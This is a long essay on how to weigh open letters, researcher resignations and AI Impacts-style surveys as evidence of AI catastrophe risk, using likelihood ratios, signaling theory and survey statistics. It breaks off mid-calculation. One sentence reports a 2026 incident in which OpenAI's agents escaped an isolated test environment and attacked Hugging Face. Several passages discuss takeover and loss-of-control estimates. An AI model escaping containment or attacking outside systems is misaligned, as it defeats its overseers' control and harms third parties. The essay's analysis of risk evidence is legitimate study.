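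Resignations involve selection too, since the news covers only the people who resign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers each have a 0.4% chance of quitting publicly over safety in a given year if the risk is real and a 0.3% chance if it is not, and that they decide independently. If the assessor picked one researcher in advance and that person quit, the likelihood ratio would be 0.4 to 0.3, or 1.33. But she hears about whoever quits. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 quits is 98.2% if the risk is real and 95.0% if it is not, so the ratio is only 1.03 if all she learns is that somebody has quit. If she knows the full count for the year, she should use that instead. A count of one would be mildly reassuring, because the expected number is four if the risk is real and three if it is not.

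Such departures are fairly regular. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement of its kind since 2023. The earlier ones included the departures of Geoffrey Hinton from Google, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026.

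### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). In its best-known example, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A listener who doesn't know the number wants to guess it as closely as possible, but the expert wants the listener to guess slightly too high.

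Suppose the quantity is a level of danger and the expert wants a response 0.1 above that level. He can't communicate exact values, because he would exaggerate them and the listener would discount them. He can only convey whether the danger is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The listener responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the expert's ideal response is 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If his bias is 0.25 or more, the listener can learn nothing from what he says.

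So speakers with an agenda may be able to credibly communicate only coarse phrases about AI, such as "a global priority". Their statements are also more precise when they go against the speaker's bias. In this example, "low" places the danger within a range covering three tenths of the scale, while the range for "high" covers seven tenths. A campaigner therefore tells the listener more by admitting that one AI system is safe than by calling another dangerous.

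Costs can make a message more credible. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how, using a model in which education teaches nothing useful. Suppose half the workers are worth 1 to an employer and the rest are worth 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of study costs the less able workers 1 and the more able ones 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of study and 1 to everyone else, the more able workers study, because they end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 instead of 1. The less able don't, because they would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Employers can therefore trust the qualification. They couldn't if study cost everyone the same, because either both groups would study or neither would.

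An assessor should ask whether an unworried person would have been less willing to give up what a signatory gave up, rather than only how much it was. Quitting a well-paid job is strong evidence of worry if the signatory believed in the work, but much weaker evidence if they already disliked the job.

Even perfect evidence of worry has limited value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insider has a 60% chance of being worried if the risk is real and a 45% chance if it is not:

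| How readily he speaks out when unworried | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| As readily as when worried | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| Half as readily | 1.10 | 10.9% |
| Never | 1.33 | 12.9% |

If someone makes a sacrifice so large that only a worried person would make it, the assessor can use the bottom row, but even a larger sacrifice wouldn't justify going beyond it. How much the risk estimate should change then depends on how well that person's worries track the truth.

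Coxon's sacrifice is real but smaller than some reports suggest. A commentary in Fortune (2026) approves of his decision to give up his Anthropic shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which interviewed him, reports that he left after four months and that employees have to stay for six before their shares vest, so he gave up shares he did not yet own. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. These figures come from Coxon himself, though Anthropic could easily contradict them. Axios also notes that earlier resigners had generally stayed for years and presumably kept their vested stock, so by this measure he gave up more than they did.

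Most signatories risk far less. Amodei himself signed "Pacing the Frontier", and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI. An employee who signs what his chief executive has signed runs little risk and might even please his manager. Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, so some of them must have seen a possible risk. In a 2024 letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which criticised the companies directly, six signatories stayed anonymous. The Hill quotes the signatories' complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. If such agreements are common, the silence of other employees is weak evidence that they feel safe.

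Some people gain from signing an open letter. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, and by early May he had announced a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). He had warned about AI for years and may have been entirely sincere, but his signature is poor evidence of that, because a pause would have held back the companies he was about to compete with.

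### What the signatories know

A signatory's worry is informative if it rests on something the assessor hasn't seen. If it rests on published arguments, the assessor can read them herself, and who found them convincing matters only as a check on her own reading.

The pause letter's signatories were mostly from outside the companies training the largest systems. The heads of those companies and several of the scientists behind their models signed the Center for AI Safety's later statement. Hundreds of people who work on current systems signed "Pacing the Frontier", and a few of their comments are informative. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, writes that the models do more of the work each month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up his team's progress. His comment is direct testimony about how automated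 AI research had become by July 2026. It is evidence about the speed of development more than about whether people will keep control of the resulting systems, and even insiders have much less evidence about control.

In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". If this is true, an assessor who had based her estimate on those people's public statements should raise that estimate. Three current colleagues then supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks agreed that AI developers believe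 their technology could cause extinction, and Joe Benton called the account broadly accurate.

These replies may be stronger evidence than the resignation. They come from people who stayed, whose employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, and who could have said that Coxon was exaggerating. But their content is narrower than it first appears. Hubinger's decade runs well past the end of the 2020s, the date in Coxon's post, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considers today's models low risk. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected competition to force it to cut corners later, a prediction that outsiders could also make. His name is also on the July list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", so anyone who had checked it already knew roughly where he stood.

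The other September statement came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent a widely used method of training language models on human feedback. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano wrote a day after joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit that there was now "a meaningful risk" of AI progress leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

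An assessor would do well to compare this statement with what Christiano had said before. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10% to 20%, and the chance of doom shortly after the arrival of human-level systems at perhaps 50%. Anyone who followed him would therefore have already accounted for his general level of concern. The new information was about timing, so someone whose estimate covers the whole century should react less than someone whose estimate stops at 2030. The statement is more credible than most because he had recently been head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and because he criticised the organisation whose board he had just joined. He stressed, though, that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI in particular.

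*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) published Christiano's November lectures, in which he described the chance of a takeover as something like a coin flip. That estimate assumes that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they will do better. His 2023 estimate of 10% to 20% had no such condition, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that his estimate has more than doubled.

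### Organisations that produce letters

The Future of Life Institute has published open letters for years. Its site lists the pause letter of March 2023, a call for AI licensing that October, a letter to world leaders in February 2024, the superintelligence statement of 2025 and the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. It will almost certainly publish another in the next year or so, whatever the facts about AI.

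The appearance of a new letter should therefore change the assessor's estimate very little. If a new letter has a 95% chance of appearing even when the risk is not real, the likelihood ratio is at most 100 to 95, or about 1.05, and an assessor who starts at 10% can't rise above 10.5%. She has to look for something that was hard to predict, such as a signatory who had always refused before.

The same limit applies to a statement whose timing depends on another event. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed what people called the "misanthropic statement". The National reports that they accused the company of weakening its own safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The signatories included Max Tegmark,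 a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner.

The letter is about Anthropic's conduct, which bears on the estimate because careless developers make catastrophe more likely. But the assessor can look up the broken pledges and the lobbying in the public record, and the letter's warning about self-improving AI repeats Anthropic's own. The organisers chose the date because of a share sale, so the date is not evidence about the danger. The signatures therefore add very little for someone who was already following Anthropic.

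### The suspicion of hype

Critics have long suspected that AI companies warn about their products to make them sound powerful, or to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. TVW reports that some sceptics think talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and could produce regulation that favours the largest firms. In November, Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about AI that improves itself while privately boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

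These are reasons to think that companies would issue warnings even if the risk were not real, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The ratio would fall below 1 only if companies warned more when the danger was small, which would be odd. Someone who becomes convinced that a chief executive's warning was pure marketing should therefore return to the estimate she had before she heard it, not to a lower one.

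The usual reply is that many warnings run against the speaker's interest. Hinton gave up his post at Google. University professors have no product to sell. Coxon told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with him. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes how the company was heading for a stock market listing at the time. Telling investors that the product might kill them, and that there is no plan yet to prevent it, seems unlikely to raise the share price.

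The reply works for those individuals but much less well for companies. Anthropic's reputation rests on caution, so a frank admission from its safety staff also fits its image. A chief executive who asks for government rules risks little if the rules will also bind his competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) offers a charitable explanation, in which every company sees the need to slow down but would fall behind if it did so alone. We can't tell from the warnings whether a company is sincere, because a sincere company in that position and an insincere one would both warn, ask for regulation and carry on building.

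A company's warning about AI might be better evidence of real concern if it comes with an action that costs the company money. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistics professor quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should force it to. If Meta had cancelled a profitable model at the same time, it would have been much harder to believe that the warning was marketing.

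### Dissent by the same rules

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is among the best-known experts who think the fears of an AI takeover are overblown. TVW quotes his view that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". If assessors raise their estimates of AI risk in response to Hinton but ignore LeCun, their estimates will drift upward. The same will happen if they don't account for the letters that never appear.

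LeCun's opinion does well on some of the five questions. He asserts something directly relevant to her hypothesis, and he has the technical knowledge to judge the arguments. But while he worked at Meta, his employer had an interest in the public staying calm about AI, which weakens his reassurance in the same way that a share sale weakens a warning. His view is also already well known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any given year he has a 95% chance of repeating it if the risk is real and a 97% chance if it is not. Repeating it would lower a 10% estimate to 9.8%. If he came to share the fear instead, which has a 5% chance if the risk is real and a 3% chance if it is not, the estimate would rise to 15.6%. A change of mind by a prominent sceptic is therefore much stronger evidence than another statement from someone who has been worried since 2023. The same is true when a prominent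 worrier becomes reassured.

Meta seems to have made such a reversal. None of its leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, but Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Wang's warning followed. However, the change is partly due to new personnel, since Wang joined in 2025 and nobody had to persuade him to abandon Meta's earlier position.

Expertise matters for dissenters as well as signatories. Common Dreams also quotes Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a theoretical cosmologist, who wrote that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming". Her opinion deserves about as much weight as that of a physicist in another field who signed the superintelligence statement.

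People who expect AI to cause a disaster have more reason to organise open letters than people who don't. An assessor therefore can't infer much from the scarcity of mass letters declaring AI safe, because such letters would be rare even if most researchers believed it was. Surveys that question both groups avoid this problem, though they have others.

### What a letter shows and what it causes

A letter can also change the risk by helping people coordinate. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a hundred researchers each privately worry, and each guesses that most of the others do too, a public list may tell them little about AI but make it much easier for them to act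 together by turning those guesses into common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" because coordination becomes possible once people in the US, China and the various companies all see that the others want to slow down.

The assessor should keep the two effects separate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a letter with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises her estimate from 10% to 11.8%, assuming policy stays the same. If she then expects the publicity to prompt action that prevents one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, her all-things-considered estimate is 11.8% × 0.9, or 10.6%. If the action would prevent 15% of them, her estimate returns to 10%, so she could reasonably find the letter alarming and still publish an unchanged estimate.

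The number of people a statement reaches bears almost entirely on its effects rather than on whether it is true. Leike's post of May 2024, which complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew over 100 million within days. Lichtenberg describes the two posts as nearly identical and attributes much of the difference in views to timing, because by 2026 a majority of Americans opposed new data centres and were ready to listen. He also mentions Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Cascades amplify true claims as readily as false ones, so the hundred million views aren't evidence for or against Coxon's claims, but they make a political response more likely. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British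 politician had called for an international treaty. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

A bill that has been introduced may never pass, and earlier letters give us reason not to assume that action will follow. The Future of Life Institute credited its pause letter with adding momentum to calls for regulation, but a year later it complained that developers had shown "beyond all doubt" that their main commitment was to speed (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Someone who had greatly lowered her risk estimate in March 2023 because she expected a pause should have reversed that change.

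Letters might also do harm. Luke Drago, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks many proposals for slowing AI would concentrate power in a few hands. If a letter leads to rules written in a panic, those rules could have that effect, and an assessor whose definition of catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment has to include that risk in her estimate.

### How much depends on the ratio

The table gives one set of ratios consistent with the reasoning above, for an assessor who has followed the subject and estimates the risk at 10% before each signal. The ratios are rough judgements for illustration, not measurements. They reflect only what each signal shows, not its effects on policy.

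| Signal | Ratio | New estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 1.05 | 10.4% | Policy demand, mostly from outsiders |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | 1.2 | 11.8% | Company heads and leading scientists name extinction |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 1.02 | 10.2% | Open to anyone, from a regular producer of letters |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1.1 | 10.9% | Many insiders, but a mild request that employers supported |
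| Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies, September 2026 | 1.1 | 10.9% | Real cost and some testimony, but few new facts |
| Christiano's statement, September 2026 | 1.15 | 11.3% | Well-informed, but only the timing was new |
| Statement against Anthropic, November 2026 | 1.01 | 10.1% | Mostly public facts about one company |

Multiplying the ratios together would be a mistake, because several of these signals share signatories or react to the same incidents.

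Someone else could defend different figures, but for most rows the difference would hardly matter. Starting from 10%, a ratio of 1.02 gives 10.2% and a ratio of 1.2 gives 11.8%, a difference of 1.6 points. A ratio of 2 gives 18.2%, but to justify it, the assessor has to believe the signal was twice as likely in a world with the risk as in a world without it, which means a world without the risk had at most a 50% chance of producing it. None of the seven signals seems to meet that standard. A letter from the same insiders might meet it if they attached unpublished test results showing a model that resisted every attempt to correct it.

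## Weighing a survey of experts

Unlike an open letter, a survey also records the people who disagree. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. A petition for slower development could have gathered hundreds of signatures from these researchers without showing that just as many wanted faster development.

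Survey organisers know whom they invited, so they can report what share replied. They can also ask for a probability, which a signature on an open letter doesn't give. But a survey doesn't show that respondents would sacrifice anything for their views. Answering AI Impacts' questions takes about 15 minutes, and the project has paid people $50 to do it.

Before using a survey result, an assessor should check whom the organisers invited, who answered and when, exactly how the questions were worded, what form the answers took, and whether the headline figure is a median or a mean.

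### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and from six venues since 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round, and its *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, covers response rates and results up to 2023.

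| Answers from | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% (general extinction question) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (general extinction question) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (general extinction question) |

The 2016 figure comes from a question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts later added the general extinction question, in which respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

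The survey software gives each respondent a randomly chosen version of the extinction question, so only some respondents see any one version. In 2022, 149 of the 738 respondents answered the general version, which some readers mistook for a sign that most had skipped it. In 2023, at least 90% of the people who saw any given ordinary question answered it. Random assignment makes each result less precise but doesn't bias it.

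### Invitations and replies

Some collections of expert opinion are not drawn from a defined population. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of the companies, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to accept. An assessor can learn the speakers' reasons from the interviews, but not what share of their colleagues agrees with them.

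An audience can be just as unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come, but the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank box and asked more than two years later, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

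AI Impacts starts from a list of published authors, which is a much better basis, but the list probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" may be more informative about what insiders think, while the survey is a better guide to the wider field. Publishing on machine learning also shows that a person understands how to build these systems, but judging whether humanity will keep control of them takes more than that.

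The larger worry is that people who didn't reply may hold different views from those who did. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk had never opened the survey. The response rate alone can't show whether that happened. In the 2024 round, 51% of those who answered some version of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, to about 95%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

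An assessor therefore needs some reason to think the people who didn't reply resemble those who did. AI Impacts offers several for its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the last page, so few quit over the extinction questions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and their median risk estimate was higher, so their lower response rate would have made the result slightly too low.

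The most useful check is that the median was also 5% among people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the headline result on their own. Non-response could still bias the result, because some researchers may avoid such surveys if they think the whole subject is a distraction. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they hadn't taken part, two of the twelve who answered gave roughly this reason, but twelve answers are far too few to estimate how common it is.

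If worried researchers are always somewhat more likely to reply, each round's estimate will be too high by a similar amount, and the trend between rounds may still be right. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, which makes it harder to assume that the bias stayed the same.

### What the wording does to the answers

The 2023 answers are too old to show what researchers think now, but they are still good evidence of how much wording affects responses. AI Impacts assigned the question versions at random, so differences in responses between versions come from the wording or from chance.

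One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, while the general question, which covers every cause, had a median of 5%. Catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than catastrophe from any cause, so the group's answers were inconsistent. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual had to contradict himself. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

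Going from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.1, from 1:19 to 1:9. A few extra words therefore moved the median more than a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 would move an assessor who started at 5%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. IFLScience quotes the 2023 paper as reporting that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave a probability of about 10% or more, compared with 38% on the older question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

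Timelines depend even more on wording. In 2023 the median researcher expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not expect the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they could presumably do every occupation too. A year later the two dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

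Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question. The older question partly answers this criticism, because it offers respondents good and neutral outcomes as well as bad ones, and its median for "extremely bad" was also 5%. A harder problem is that the extinction question also covers disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of its 5% is extinction. AI Impacts added disempowerment to include outcomes that would effectively be the end of humanity without killing everyone, and it concedes that many respondents may have been thinking mostly of those.

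People often lose this distinction when they repeat the survey's result. TVW quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who summed up the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on building it. The survey question didn't require that everyone die, and it didn't ask respondents to assume that people would go on building AI. An assessor estimating the risk of extinction has to lower the survey's number before comparing it with her own, and the survey doesn't show by how much.

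Other surveys use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned over three rounds in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a severe cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. The result sounds far more alarming than anything from AI Impacts, but it includes these smaller events.

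### The form of the answer

The format of the answer can matter as much as the question. Only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, according to Portfolio. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which asked for a probability, about half of respondents gave existential risk at least 10%. The samples and methods differed, but the same person could consistently give both answers. They might worry most about false information, which 83% of the 2024 respondents found substantially or extremely concerning, and still think extinction has a one in ten chance.

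When a survey offers ranges as answers, the lowest range can group together very different probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 answers to a question about how likely it is that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. The lowest option was 0–20%, and 26% of respondents chose it. That group could have included people who thought the probability was 19% and people who thought it was one in a million.

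A blank box for a percentage allows smaller answers but may not encourage them. AI Impacts discusses an experiment, reported in 2023, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for extinction probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times smaller than those given in the usual format.

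If that result carried over to AI researchers, a reported 5% could mean almost anything. Grace has several reasons to doubt that it does. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would have little reason to enter 5 rather than 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers can't all stand for tiny probabilities. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have had more time to notice that they meant something smaller, yet they give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by researchers who haven't. She also knows of only one observation of the effect.

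It also isn't clear which format produces better answers. The lightning example suggests what size of number to give, just as a percentage box suggests numbers between 1 and 100. A person whose answer falls a millionfold when the format changes probably had no settled probability to report.

Errors among the smallest answers hardly affect the median, but they can greatly affect some other ways of combining answers, such as averaging log-odds. If one respondent answers 10% and another answers 1%, their plain average is 5.5%, and averaging their log-odds gives 3.2%. If the second respondent really meant 0.0001%, the plain average is still about 5%, but the log-odds average falls to 0.03%. Before using a log-odds average from a survey, an assessor should find out how carefully its respondents distinguished between small probabilities.

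### Median and mean

On the general question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The gap is large because the researchers disagreed so widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The highest answers pull the mean up a long way, but the median would stay the same if those answers were even higher. Journalists sometimes confuse the two measures, and IFLScience called the 5% a mean.

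The mean is the probability for someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's answer. The median is the answer of the researcher in the middle, and a few extreme answers can't move it much. Neither is the opinion of the field as a whole. An assessor can use either, but switching between them changes the odds by a factor of about 3.7, far more than any letter she is likely to see should change them.

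Median probabilities also need not add up to 100%, even when the outcomes cover everything that could happen. In 2016 the medians for five possible long-run effects of machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%. Means would add up to 100% if each person's answers did.

A median can also jump when opinion has barely changed, because people tend to give round numbers. Between 2023 and 2024 the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions together, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% was at least 41% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, a net shift of at most one researcher in ten. It would therefore be misleading to describe the doubled median as researchers now thinking the risk is twice as high.

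### How old the answers are

The respondents answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish their answers until September 2026, a month full of warnings from AI company employees. Anyone who goes by the publication date could mistake the survey for the field's response to those warnings. The respondents also couldn't have taken account of later events such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

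Old answers can still correct an assessor's beliefs about the past. If she had assumed that concern among researchers began with the incidents of 2026, the survey shows that it began earlier. Grace makes a similar case for the whole series of surveys. Even unreliable guesses are enough to refute the claim people used to make that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a strong reason for reassurance if it were true. But an assessor who already knew the 2022 and 2023 results had no such mistake to correct, and her estimate already reflected most of the 2024 result.

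The survey can also show a trend, if she dates it correctly. The median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Researchers' views therefore probably changed between December 2024 and September 2026, but the trend doesn't show how much their views on catastrophe changed, or in which direction.

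A newer poll may be too small to show whether opinion has changed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, compared with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024. But even if the researchers are a random sample, a figure near 40% from 103 answers has a margin of error of more than nine points either way. The two polls also asked different questions. The difference between their results amounts to about five people in the newer poll, which is weak evidence of a trend.

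### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study of warning signs described earlier, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute questions the same experts repeatedly instead of drawing a new sample each time, which makes changes of opinion easier to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people answer each round and their answers are as spread out as those of the 2023 researchers. With a new sample each time, the change in the mean has a standard error (the typical size of a change due to chance alone) of 1.9 percentage points. If the same people answer both rounds and their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.8 points. The advantage shrinks if members leave, particularly if the unworried ones leave first.

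The panel's 2025 results suggest that experts expect AI to matter a great deal but disagree about how fast it will advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. About a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with the public's median of 10%. But the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

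In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Raising these experts' estimates of catastrophe in proportion would confuse how soon powerful AI arrives with how likely it is to end badly.

It helps to separate the chance that powerful AI arrives from the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, as Carlsmith did with his own estimate. In an invented example, an expert gives powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it arrives. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is therefore 4%. If her record on benchmarks shows that the chance of arrival should have been 60%, the estimate rises to 6%. Correcting that error alone can't raise it above 10%, even if arrival were certain. On a question with no deadline, such as AI Impacts' general one, an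 earlier arrival might hardly change the answer.

The 10% estimate is a judgement about how hard AI is to control and how well people will respond, and benchmarks don't test either directly. Faster progress could raise the risk by leaving less time for safety work. But an expert who was too pessimistic about AI's abilities might also have been too pessimistic about its usefulness in making other AI systems safe. A poor forecasting record is mainly a reason to give all of someone's numbers less weight, including the reassuring ones. It would be more informative if the members who forecast benchmarks most accurately also gave consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the rest. Even then, skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not extend to predicting an event with no precedent.

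### When a median rises from 5% to 6%

Suppose the median risk in a survey rises from 5% in one round to 6% in the next. Each round has 1,321 answers, as many as the general question received in 2023, and the other numbers in this example are invented. In the old round, 634 people (48%) gave an answer above 5%. In the new round, 667 people (50.5%) did, and the middle answer was 6%. The rise in the median therefore depends on a difference of 33 people.

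If both rounds were random samples from the same population, the difference between those percentages would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. If no researcher had changed her mind, chance would still produce a rise at least as large as the observed 2.5 points about one time in ten.

The actual change in the mean between 2023 and 2024 was somewhat clearer. The mean rose by 2.1 points, about twice the standard error of the change, assuming that about half the 2024 respondents saw the general question, as in 2023, and that their answers were as spread out. Chance would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

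These calculations deal only with random error, which can be tiny even in a survey that provides very little evidence. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and got a mean of 10.2%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo what people had already written.

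Next the assessor should check whether the mix of respondents changed between rounds. Suppose researchers from one region made up 20% of respondents in the old round and 29% in the new one. In both rounds, 70% of them gave answers above 5%, compared with 42.5% of everyone else. The overall share giving answers above 5% then rises from 48% to 50.5%, as reported, though neither group has changed its opinion. If the organisers publish results by region, she can recalculate the new round with the old proportions, which removes the rise in this example.

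If they don't, she has to allow for the possibility. She thinks researchers' opinion had a 30% chance of shifting upward if the risk is real and a 25% chance if it is not, which is a ratio of 1.2. A true shift would produce a reported rise like this one 60% of the time. Without a shift, chance or a changed mix of respondents would still produce one 20% of the time. The probability of the reported rise is then

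0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 32% if the risk is real

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 30% if it is not

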